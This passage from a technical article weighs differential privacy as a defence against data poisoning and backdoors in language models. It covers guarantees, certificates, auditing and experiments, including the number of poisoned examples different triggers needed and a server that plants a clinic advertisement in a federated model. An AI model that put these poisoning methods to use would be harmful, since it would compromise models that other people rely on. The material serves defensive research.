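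Under a user-level guarantee, all the text from one account counts as k = 1. But anyone can open more accounts, and 250 posts from 250 fake accounts count as k = 250. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the checks that stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Much web text can't be reliably tied to an author, so a developer has to group it by something else, such as the website's domain, and an attacker can buy domains.

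Larger units also weaken the guarantee if the noise stays the same. If each record held ten sequences, VaultGemma's dataset would have a tenth as many records. With the same noise and the same number of records per batch, each record would enter batches ten times as often, and the estimated μ would be ten times as large. The limit on a one-in-a-million behaviour would then stay below 1% only up to five poisoned records. Whether this protects better than counting sequences depends on how widely the attacker can spread the poison.

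Under private fine-tuning, a backdoor planted in pretraining is part of the clean baseline, and it may not be visible before fine-tuning. In the agent experiments, the file-path trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, though this figure varied from 1% to 85% between seeds. It worked on 92% after fine-tuning on clean conversations, which taught the model the format in which it could act on the planted rule. A developer who ran that fine-tuning step privately would have a valid guarantee for every fine-tuning example and might still release a model with the backdoor.

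Adding noise during fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the backdoor by accident. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a public model with 6 billion parameters, with and without differential privacy, and found no significant difference in how well it kept facts from pretraining. They did not test planted behaviours, but an association learned from poisoned pretraining documents is stored in the same parameters as those facts.

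The figures are more favourable when the base model is trustworthy and the attacker can reach only a few fine-tuning examples. In the private run that Abadi and colleagues worked out, the Gaussian estimate is that ten poisoned examples can raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to at most 1.3%. Ten examples covers part of the range in which the adapter backdoors began to succeed, but it is far fewer than the 750 to 1,000 that the tool-call backdoor needed.

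### The price of a smaller ε

At ε = 2, VaultGemma already gives up a good deal of quality. Its developers compare it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | TriviaQA (recalling facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
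| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

The gap is widest on trivia, where the private model correctly answers fewer than a third as many questions as Gemma 3, which was trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

The VaultGemma team planned its training run with a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts the loss of a large one. For private training, the inputs are the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-to-batch ratio (the noise multiplier divided by the batch size). For each small configuration, the team tried seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses and took the rate at its lowest point as the best. They then repeated the training at five lengths to extrapolate to longer runs. The predicted loss for VaultGemma was within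 1% of the actual loss.

More noise lowers μ but makes the model worse unless the batch grows too. VaultGemma's batch already needed 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, each processing 64 rounds of four sequences per step.

For a guarantee against 250 poisoned sequences, with the same target of 1% and the same batch, the noise multiplier would have to rise from 0.61 to about 1.5 on the Gaussian estimate. For the 660 sequences that 250 documents would touch, it would have to rise to about 3.6, nearly six times the original noise. A developer could enlarge the batch in proportion to limit the loss of quality, but with diminishing returns, because a larger batch also includes each poisoned sequence more often. At VaultGemma's noise-to-batch ratio and number of steps, μ cannot fall below about 0.021, however large the batch. At that minimum, the limit on a one-in-a-million behaviour would exceed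 1% at about 116 sequences, or some 44 documents. Beyond that, the developer has to accept a worse model or find more data. With everything else unchanged, five times as much clean text would be enough for 250 sequences, which for VaultGemma would be 65 trillion tokens.

Lower benchmark scores may understate the harm. Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma and several ordinary models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split the results into single claims and measured the share that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated all of those articles. On articles about artificial intelligence, VaultGemma beat GPT-2, 43.2% to 27.7%, but still fell well short of Gemma 3's 51.9%.

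The loss was smaller in private fine-tuning but followed the same order. On the articles about artificial intelligence, the share of supported claims was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore produced no measurable gain in accuracy. Both values of ε are more than two hundred times the 0.037 that tolerating 250 poisoned examples would require. Ramesh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way private training spreads probability over more candidate tokens, so that a model that has not learned a fact tends to write something false instead.

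One controlled experiment trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over data containing invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how many times each fact appeared. Without noise, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, even though the most frequent facts appeared 900 times over the training run. The test was small, with five facts at each frequency, and a large corpus would dilute the noise. Still, the results give some reason to think a planted association would have to recur far more often under private training than in the experiments that needed 250 documents, which all used ordinary training.

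The inequality that limits the attacker also limits how well a model can learn rare facts. Suppose a developer reaches ε = 0.037, and 250 sequences in the corpus correctly name the founder of a small town. If a model trained without those sequences would give the name once in a million replies, a model trained with them can give it in at most about 1% of replies. The bound is the same for true and planted statements, so any guarantee strong enough to stop 250 examples from teaching a rare behaviour also stops 250 examples from reliably teaching an equally unlikely fact. A developer who wants the model to state such facts has to supply them another way, such as through a search tool.

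## What must be known before the limit becomes a certificate

Every limit so far compares a poisoned model with a clean one. Developers would rather promise something absolute, for example that their model sends users to an attacker's cryptocurrency wallet in fewer than one reply in 10,000, even if someone has altered ten training examples. Such a promise, once proven, is called a certificate. At ε = 0.5, and ignoring δ, ten altered examples can multiply a probability by at most 148. The promise therefore holds if clean training produces the wallet address in fewer than 6.7 replies in ten million. Differential privacy gives the factor of 148, but the developer has to establish the rate under clean training some other way.

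### Why the clean baseline is hard to find

The direct way to measure the baseline is to train a model on clean data and count how often it produces the target behaviour. But the attacker may already have altered the only dataset available, and the developer can't tell which data is poisoned. Sometimes the baseline can be estimated by reasoning instead. For example, a clean model could produce the 40-digit wallet address only by chance. But for a broad behaviour, such as recommending a brand or giving a wrong dose, the baseline depends on everything else in the data.

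Clean data would not be enough either, because the baseline is an average over all the models that clean training could produce, and a developer normally trains only one. Even if that model never writes the planted link in a million test replies, the test doesn't show how often another run would produce a model that always writes it. If n clean runs all end well, the share of bad runs could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence. After 100 good runs that is 3%, and 148 times 3% is more than 100%, so the limit excludes nothing. To promise that ten altered examples cannot push the rate above 1%, the developer would need about 44,000 clean runs without a bad one, or about 7,000 using the Gaussian curve with μ = 0.101. In practice the developer has to assume that clean runs resemble each other, and the certificate depends on that assumption.

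Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the guarantee also has to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token triggers. Each gives a prompt with its own baseline, and some of these baselines are high. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) point out in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that a model will reproduce a text it has never seen if the prompt includes the text and asks the model to print it. Similarly, any clean model writes German when a user asks for it, so a guarantee that the model never switches to German would be false even without an attacker.

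An attacker can look for a trigger that already gets a clean model to produce the behaviour 1% of the time, perhaps because its wording makes the model more likely to comply. At ε = 0.5, the attacker then needs at least 8 poisoned examples to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 27 if the baseline is one in a million.

A developer can limit the guarantee to a described set of prompts and argue that the baseline is low on all of them. If the set is small enough to list, however, the developer could run the finished model on it and count the bad outputs. The guarantee matters most for prompts that nobody has thought to try, and their baseline is unknown.

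### Certificates for classifiers

Image classifiers and spam filters choose one label from a short list, and researchers have found a way to certify their predictions without the clean data. They start from the dataset they have, poisoned or not, and ask how many examples would have to change before the predicted label changes. Suppose the label for a photo would stay the same after any change to ten or fewer examples. If an attacker has altered at most ten, undoing the attack would not change the label, so training on the clean data would have given the same one.

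In *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), Liu, Cullen and colleagues claim to be the first to use differential privacy for certificates of this kind. Ma and colleagues' earlier limit applied to an expected loss, whereas each new certificate applies to a single test item. Liu, Cullen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the dataset, the training algorithm and the rule for choosing the label, has unlimited computing power, and can add, delete or modify up to a fixed number of examples.

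The certificate comes from the gap between the two most likely labels. Suppose 90% of private training runs on the data at hand label a photo "cat" and 5% label it "dog". Under pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1, changing 14 examples leaves "cat" with at least 22.2% and "dog" with at most 20.3%, so "cat" remains the most likely label. With 15 changes the two limits cross, and this simple calculation no longer guarantees the label. Both starting percentages come from training on data the developer has, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how a model trained on clean data would label the photo.

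Liu and colleagues report that their certificates cover more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects and animals). That comparison now looks too favourable, because *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* traces an error in earlier group accounting to their work. The accounting underestimated how far several altered examples in one batch can shift the gradient sum.

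The 2026 paper gives a quick correction that is valid but looser than necessary, because it treats every batch that contains any altered example as if it contained all of them. With 100 altered examples, each with a 0.256% chance of entering a batch, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the correction treats 23% of batches as if they contained all 100, although fewer than 3% contain more than one. The paper's main method avoids this by weighting each possible number of altered examples by its probability, as Ganesh's analysis does.

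Its theorem uses the whole curve δₖ(ε) for k altered examples, known as the privacy profile. Let p₁ be the probability of the winning label on the data at hand and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change if

max over ε of exp(−ε) · (p₁ − δₖ(ε)) + max over ε of exp(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δₖ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest that the winning label's probability can fall, and the second is the lowest that the probability of not choosing the runner-up can fall. If they add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. Each term uses whichever ε gives the best limit, and the condition must hold for each of the k + 1 ways to divide k changes into additions and removals.

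The researchers took an image network trained on public photos and trained it further with DP-SGD on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The noise multiplier was 3, the expected batch size was 128 images, and the main runs made eight passes over the data. They measured certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate against a given number of changes. The privacy profile gave better results than the Rényi accounting that Liu and colleagues used. Longer training weakened the certificates.

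The probabilities p₁ and p₂ are averages over training runs, so the researchers have to train many models and compute a confidence limit from the labels they give. For the CIFAR-10 settings, the Gaussian estimate is μ ≈ 0.049 per altered image. That makes it possible to estimate how the number of trained models affects the certificate for a photo on which all of them agree, at 95% confidence:

| Models trained, all giving the same label | Lower limit on p₁ | Altered images tolerated |
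|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 10 | 74% | about 13 |
| 100 | 97% | about 38 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | about 56 |

A single model gives no certificate. The paper lists the computation needed to train many models as a limitation but describes it as manageable, since the developer can train them in parallel and in advance. That is reasonable for a small image network that trains on one GPU, but a single VaultGemma training run took 2,048 specialised chips. The certificate also applies to the majority label across runs, so a developer who ships one model can rely only on the probability that it agrees with the majority.

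A backdoor changes the test image as well as the training data, so the paper adds random noise to the image before classifying it. The noise makes a small trigger, such as a faint pattern, hard to distinguish from no trigger. The certificate then links the label of the triggered image after poisoned training to the label of the clean image after clean training, which removes the need for a separate baseline for the trigger. By the Gaussian estimate, the certificate for a photo with p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1% holds for up to about 47 altered training images, or about 42 if the attacker may also add a trigger as large as one standard deviation of the noise. This method relies on a slightly altered photo keeping its correct label, whereas one added word in a prompt can change the right answer.

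### Text has no runner-up

When a classifier chooses among ten labels, the winning label always has a probability of at least 10%, and usually far more. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. The most likely reply may have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the next most likely, which differs in one word, may have almost the same. Changing one training example could reverse their order, so a certificate based on the gap between their probabilities would tolerate no changes to the training data. Their order also hardly matters, since either reply is fine.

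A developer can reduce a model's possible replies to a short list of outcomes by sorting them into two groups, those with the planted link and those without. But an attack that puts the link in 40% of replies has succeeded, even though most replies still lack it. A useful certificate for text therefore has to limit how often an unwanted output appears, which requires knowing how often it would appear without the poisoned data.

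After a developer finds a suspicious link in a model's replies, retraining on the same data can help show how many examples an attacker altered. Suppose the developer trains repeatedly at ε = 0.5 and finds the link in half of all replies to some prompt. Ignoring δ, ten altered examples can explain this only if clean training would have produced the link in at least 0.34% of replies. If that rate is implausible for the link, the attacker altered more than ten examples.

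Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify the output itself and use votes in place of noise. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. In the worst case, one altered example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on its part, but it has no effect on the others. The vote therefore needs no clean dataset as a reference. (The method also has a reading in terms of privacy. Picking one of N parts at random and training only on it satisfies differential privacy for k altered examples with ε = 0 and δ = k/N.)

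A reply is stable if no attacker with a given budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attacker can turn it into one of a set of harmful replies fixed in advance. Stability suits laboratory instructions, where writing 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 may matter. Validity is enough for household advice, where the opening word may change as long as the model does not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

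Validity is easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on a token, with 13 votes for the top choice, 5 for the next and 2 for a harmful one. An attacker who controls four models could force a tie by moving four votes from the top choice to the second, so the certificate for stability covers three altered examples. The attacker would have to move six votes from the top choice to the harmful token to make it win, so the certificate for validity covers five.

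In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter model on each part to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the combined system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

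Open-ended replies were much harder to protect. With 20 parts and one altered example, the stability certificate for a model aligned on human preference data covered the first 6.1 tokens on average. With nine altered examples, it covered half a token. The validity certificate kept the model from producing a given harmful reply for 20.8 tokens with one altered example and 9.2 with nine. These validity figures are for one exact text and do not cover rewordings of it.

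The vote count applies equally to a prompt that contains a trigger, because the models vote on the prompt they receive. But Ghitu and Wicker restrict their claims to ordinary training-time poisoning and name triggered backdoors as an open problem. All 500 models also start from a public base model, so they may all inherit a backdoor from its pretraining and vote for the output it produces.

### Comparing with a model the developer trusts

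A developer can avoid both the missing clean data and the average over training runs by choosing one particular model as the reference. Vyas and colleagues proposed this for copyright, where the worry is that a model will reproduce a protected work from its training data. For each work they assume a "safe" model that never had access to it. A model is near access-free if, on any prompt x, no reply is more than 2ᵇ times as likely as it is under the safe model, where b is a number of bits. For any set of replies S it follows that

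p(S | x) ≤ 2ᵇ · safe(S | x).

The inequality looks like pure differential privacy with 2ᵇ in place of exp(ε), but here the developer can run the safe model and calculate the probability it gives to any reply on any prompt. Vyas and colleagues suggest training this model on a small dataset that people have checked closely, or on data older than the protected work. For poisoning, the older data would be a copy of the web from before the attacker's pages appeared.

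One algorithm filters the replies of an ordinary model. It draws a reply, and if the ordinary model's probability of producing that reply is more than 2ᵇ times the safe model's, it rejects the reply and draws another. If it accepts half of all draws, any behaviour can occur at most 2 · 2ᵇ times as often as it does under the safe model.

The allowance has to grow with the length of the reply. If the ordinary model is better than the safe one by half a bit per token on average, the difference over 200 tokens is about 100 bits, and the service must either allow roughly that much or reject most good replies. An allowance of 100 bits is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The filter would still block the wallet address, which has a clean probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but it could not guarantee to block the random ten-letter web domain, which has a clean probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. A small, carefully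 checked dataset produces a weaker safe model, which makes the necessary allowance larger.

Another of their algorithms needs no trusted data. It splits the training data into halves, trains a model on each, and makes the probability of each reply proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If all the poison is in one half, the model trained on the other half is clean, and the developer doesn't have to know which model that is. Suppose the poisoned model gives a planted reply half of the time and otherwise behaves like the clean model, which never gives it. The combined model never gives it either. In general, the combined model gives a reply at most as often as the clean model does, divided by the overlap between the two models. An overlap of 1 means that the two models give every reply the same probability.

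Unlike the limit from group privacy, this one doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples, so 250 documents in one half can do no more than the overlap allows. But an attacker with two documents can try to place one in each half. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear in up to m training examples by using more parts. With 250 poisoned documents, a defender would need 251 parts to be sure that one is clean.

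The overlap can also be tiny on the prompts that trigger the attack. Suppose that on such a prompt the poisoned model always gives the planted reply, while the clean model gives it one time in a million. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every other reply, so after rescaling, the combined model always gives the planted reply. The limit allows this because it equals the clean rate divided by the overlap, and both are one in a million, which makes the limit 1. A service could measure the overlap and decline to answer when it is too small, but the definition doesn't require this.

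*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this sort of failure can defeat copyright protection. For some training algorithms, the two-half method reproduces a training text word for word when the prompt contains only the text's unprotected ideas. A trigger similarly elicits the planted reply without containing it.

Cohen's other example uses a fixed series of prompts, each of which recovers a few more bits of the training data. Near access-freeness limits each reply separately, so the limits add up across replies. With a limit of 1 bit per reply, ten replies can together be 1,024 times as likely as under the safe model. The ε from private training covers all replies together, and also whatever a later developer does with the weights. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still be near access-free, provided it never writes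 the protected text. A planted rule could likewise stay in the weights until further fine-tuning brought it out, as happened in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments.

Cohen's replacement compares a user's chance of copying a protected work in reality with their chance in a "clean room", where training leaves out the work and everything derived from it. A user who would copy the work with probability at most β in the clean room must copy it with probability at most κ in reality. A user who pastes in a text and asks the model to print it would probably copy it even in the clean room, so the definition gives no guarantee for that user.

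This sensibly handles prompts that already elicit the behaviour, and it suits backdoors well. Someone who unknowingly pastes a document containing a trigger still has a low β, because the trigger has no special effect on a clean model. If that user's β for a planted reply is one in a million, the text bound at ε = 2 gives a κ of about 7.4 in a million after one poisoned example.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets the definition if the developer has removed duplicates so thoroughly that no two training items derive from the same protected work. Cohen concedes that preparing enough such data to pretrain a large model is unrealistic. Copyright holders don't usually scatter copies of their work to defeat deduplication, but a poisoner would reword each copy to do so, and every copy that survives multiplies the limit again.

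## What happens when privately trained models are poisoned

In experiments, most privately trained models resisted more poisoned examples than their guarantees cover. Attacks still succeeded against many of them once the attacker added enough poisoned examples.

### Attacks on private regression

Ma and colleagues attacked two simple private models: logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They added the privacy noise either to the trained parameters or to the loss before training. Their attacker picked k training items and adjusted them in small steps to lower the expected attack loss. The best version of the attack simulated the private learner, drawing fresh noise at each step. It chose its k items by first computing an attack that could alter every training item, then keeping the ones that changed most.

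On 317 artificial data points at ε = 0.1, the attacks grew stronger as k, the number of altered items, rose from 20 to 100. For one attack, which tried to move the parameters to a chosen target, the expected loss was 3.43 with 10 altered items and 1.20 with all 317 altered. The theorem allows the loss to fall much further, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its value on clean data. Ordinary logistic regression on the fully poisoned data gives parameters whose loss is only about 0.08, so most of the remaining loss comes from the noise that the private learner adds however well the attacker has prepared the data.

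The attacks also worked on real data. On a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal, and the attack loss fell below the level at which a classifier is undecided. At ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially reduced the attack loss when the attacker wanted the model to rate a poor wine highly. On the artificial data, with k fixed at 100, the attacks came closer to the theoretical limit as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

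In every experiment, the attacks had less effect than the limit allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the limit is too pessimistic because it uses only the definition of differential privacy and nothing about the particular learner.

### Clipping and noise tested separately

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested the two parts separately on small classifiers, often with too little noise for any useful guarantee. They expected clipping to help because poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones. When they retrained a model with one poisoned example, that example's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one, compared with 1.14 times under DP-SGD.

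The main attack plants slightly altered items with correct labels so that the model misclassifies one chosen test item. For each target, the attacker could try up to 100 candidate poisons, one at a time. On a linear model that sorted shoppers by their purchases, the attack succeeded for 46.6% of targets under ordinary training and for 9.3% when the researchers clipped gradients to a length of 0.1. On a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the same threshold cut success from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half of its accuracy. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 gave the same protection, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

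Clipping did not stop an attacker who could plant several examples for one target. On the shopping data, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping threshold, though the average number of examples needed rose from 1.08 at the loosest threshold to 5.43 at the tightest. Several clipped gradients pointing the same way in one batch can have the same effect as one large unclipped gradient.

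Noise stopped this attack, but it also greatly reduced the models' accuracy. At a noise multiplier of 0.4, the linear model's attack success rate fell to 7.1%, and the model lost 75% of its accuracy. At 1.0, a small neural network's attack success rate fell to 0%, and the network lost 61% of its accuracy. The Gaussian estimate for DP-SGD puts μ for the retraining stage at roughly 16 for the linear model and 0.9 for the neural network. So the linear model had no meaningful guarantee, even with enough noise to make it nearly useless.

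Clipping did not help against one attack that aimed to lower accuracy overall. The attack added 40% as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones, and most of them were 3,970 copies of a single image of a coat. An ordinary linear model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model trained with clipping at a threshold of 2.0 lost 21.7%. Randomly flipped labels lowered accuracy by only 2.8%, and clipping at 4.0 reduced that loss to 1.1%. Hong and colleagues call the first attack unrealistic, since anyone looking at the data would notice thousands of identical images.

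In one experiment, private training on clean data reduced the success of later poisoning, though no guarantee covers this effect. After the model was retrained in the ordinary way on poisoned data, single-example attacks succeeded for 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when the first stage was also ordinary. Private training may have left the model harder to disturb. Attacks with several examples still succeeded for 100% of targets.

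Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, moved the experiment to text. They planted the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts and gave those texts the wrong label. They report success as the share of triggered test texts that received the attacker's label, minus the share that received it without the trigger. For BERT, a language model with about 109 million parameters that they trained as a classifier, one set of results was:

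| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 100 | 90.7% | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 500 | 75.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| TREC (short questions) | 25 | 100% | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

Clipping and noise limited the attack more together than either did alone. In the DBPedia row, each on its own made the attack more successful because it also improved training. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 99.1%, and the model learned the planted rule along with everything else.

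Other settings gave better protection. Clipping a hundred times harder on DBPedia removed the backdoor from BERT without reducing accuracy, and clipping ten times harder on IMDb removed it but lowered accuracy by about three points. On the much smaller TREC dataset, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time when accuracy had dropped to 92.8%, and its success rate fell to 16% only when accuracy fell to 62%. Protection can begin abruptly as clipping tightens. For a small convolutional network on DBPedia, the paper's text reports an attack success rate of 0.8% at a clipping threshold of 10⁻⁴, but its appendix reports 98.8% at that threshold and 0.2% at 10⁻⁵.

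Xu and colleagues did not test a privacy guarantee. They report no ε, and their combined setting on IMDb and DBPedia used a noise multiplier of 0.005. With so little noise, a clipped gradient is up to 200 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction, so anyone who saw a single noisy sum could tell that the example behind that gradient was in the batch.

### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model

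In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested how DP-SGD affects a backdoor in a much larger model, with stated values of ε. Their library measures how a defence against one risk affects others. They took Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta, added a small set of trainable parameters and a final layer that chooses between two labels, and trained it to judge whether film reviews in the SST-2 dataset were positive or negative.

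The training set had 67,349 examples. To poison one, the researchers inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random position and assigned it the attacker's chosen label. They poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of the set, trained with and without DP-SGD, and repeated each configuration five times. They measured accuracy on 872 separate reviews.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
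|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With ordinary training, accuracy was about 96% at every level of poisoning, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

With 67 poisoned examples, private training almost completely removed a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. The remaining success rates of 2.0% and 3.6% may come from ordinary errors, since the private models misclassify between 6% and 10% of ordinary reviews. With 673 poisoned examples, the private models misclassified about half of the triggered reviews, and with 3,367 they were as compromised as the undefended models.

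Even without a defence, six poisoned examples were too few for a reliable attack. In a companion experiment with the same attack, their success ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% across five runs. DP-SGD therefore had its largest measured effect in a fairly narrow range, roughly from the number of poisoned examples at which a model trained without DP-SGD starts to learn the trigger to a few hundred.

Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows the group privacy limit, because protection holds for a few poisoned examples and fades as their number grows. The general shape matches, but the limit weakens at much smaller numbers than the observed protection does. For a clean baseline of 1%, pure differential privacy at ε = 1 sets no limit at all from five poisoned examples. Even the more favourable Gaussian curve, with δ at one in 100,000, allows the planted label in half of triggered reviews at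 nine examples. At ε = 8, the Gaussian curve allows it in more than half at two examples. The protection seen at 67 examples must therefore come from something the guarantee does not describe.

The researchers compared DP-SGD with ONION, a defence against text backdoors that uses another language model to find and delete words that make a sentence look less natural. ONION deleted the trigger from every triggered review in every run, and the attack success rate stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% however many examples they poisoned. ONION lowered accuracy by about two points. It still worked at 3,367 poisoned examples, when DP-SGD no longer did. But the trigger, "cf", is easy to spot. An ordinary phrase would be harder for ONION to detect, while DP-SGD's guarantee would stay the same.

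The experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether the protection ends at a certain number of poisoned examples or at a certain share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters in ordinary training, but private training may differ. If the batch size, noise and number of steps stay the same, adding clean data means that each poisoned example enters fewer batches, so the poisoned examples' combined contribution to each update shrinks relative to the noise. By that reasoning, their share of the data should matter more. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many clean reviews and the same 673 poisoned examples would test this.

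### Models that write text

The model in this experiment only picks one of two labels and doesn't write text. A planted reply of several sentences is harder to produce than a wrong label, because the model has to choose many tokens in a row correctly. But a clean model almost never writes such a reply by accident, so even a low success rate would be easy to see.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, attacked models that answer questions in their own words. For example, several hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own records and send the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them. The attacker is the server. It reconstructs some of the hospitals' training text from the updates, adds a trigger such as "Can you suggest a clinic?" with an answer that recommends a particular clinic, and fine-tunes the averaged model on the altered text just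 before release.

The attack needs few examples, but its success depends on where the text comes from. When a Llama model of 8 billion parameters was trained on 200 examples, 20 of them containing the trigger, the advertisement appeared on 95% of triggered questions if the text came from the hospitals' own data and 32% if it came from a public medical dataset. Light clipping and noise of the kind used in differential privacy left success at between 95% and 100%, though Zhu and colleagues do not present this as a practical private defence.

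The result is little evidence for or against the group privacy limit, because the server adds its 20 poisoned examples in a training step that has no guarantee. A guarantee for the hospitals' records limits only what each record contributes to the averaged model, which is made before that step. Noise could still help if the hospitals added enough of it before sending their updates. The server could then no longer reconstruct their text and might have to use public data, which worked far less well.

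### Auditing

Researchers also use poisoning to audit privacy. If a limit on ε implies a limit on how much a planted example can change a model, then a large measured change implies that ε cannot be small. Auditing therefore gives a lower limit on ε to compare with the upper limit that the accountant proves.

An auditor trains many models on a dataset with a planted example and as many on the same dataset without it, then tests each model for the planted behaviour. Ignoring δ, differential privacy requires

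ε ≥ ln(share of models showing it with the example / share showing it without).

Suppose the behaviour appears in 200 of 500 models trained with the example and in 10 of 500 trained without it. The shares are 40% and 2%, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 3.0. Some of the difference could be luck, so the auditor uses the lowest plausible value for the first share, about 35.7%, and the highest for the second, about 3.7%. This gives ε ≥ 2.3 with 95% confidence. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, either the proof or the code would almost certainly be wrong. With 500 models of each kind, the auditor could prove at most that ε ≥ 4.9, even if every poisoned model and no clean one showed the behaviour.

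In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used poisoning attacks to audit private training. Ordinary backdoors worked poorly because gradient clipping weakens them, so the researchers designed a backdoor for clipped training. It places the poisoned examples in a direction in which the clean data hardly varies, so the clean gradients do little to hide their effect. The auditor may also plant k poisoned examples, take the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome probabilities with and without them, and divide it by k, as group privacy allows.

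That division makes large poisoning attacks weak audits, as the success rates from the *AMULET* experiment roughly illustrate. At ε = 1, raising the number of poisoned examples from 6 to 673 increased the attack success rate from 1.3% to 50.2%. The logarithm of the ratio of these rates is 3.7, and dividing it by the 667 additional examples gives a lower bound on ε of about 0.006, compared with the claimed value of 1. The best audits use one example or very few, chosen to have as much influence as possible.

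Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is too expensive, so recent audits get more information from each run. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which ones were included. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. An auditor who guesses right 600 times out of 1,000 can conclude that ε is at least about 0.3.

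Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed planted texts that language models remember more easily than those in earlier audits. On a model with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, their audit gave a lower limit of about 1, so the true value lies somewhere between the two. A stronger planted text might raise the lower limit, and a better proof might reduce the upper one.

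An audit puts a lower limit on what a poisoning attacker can do. A lower limit of 1 on epsilon means that some planted example changes the odds of some outcome by a factor of about 2.7, and that no future proof can rule out that influence. Attackers may be able to do more.

### Why models resist more than their guarantees require

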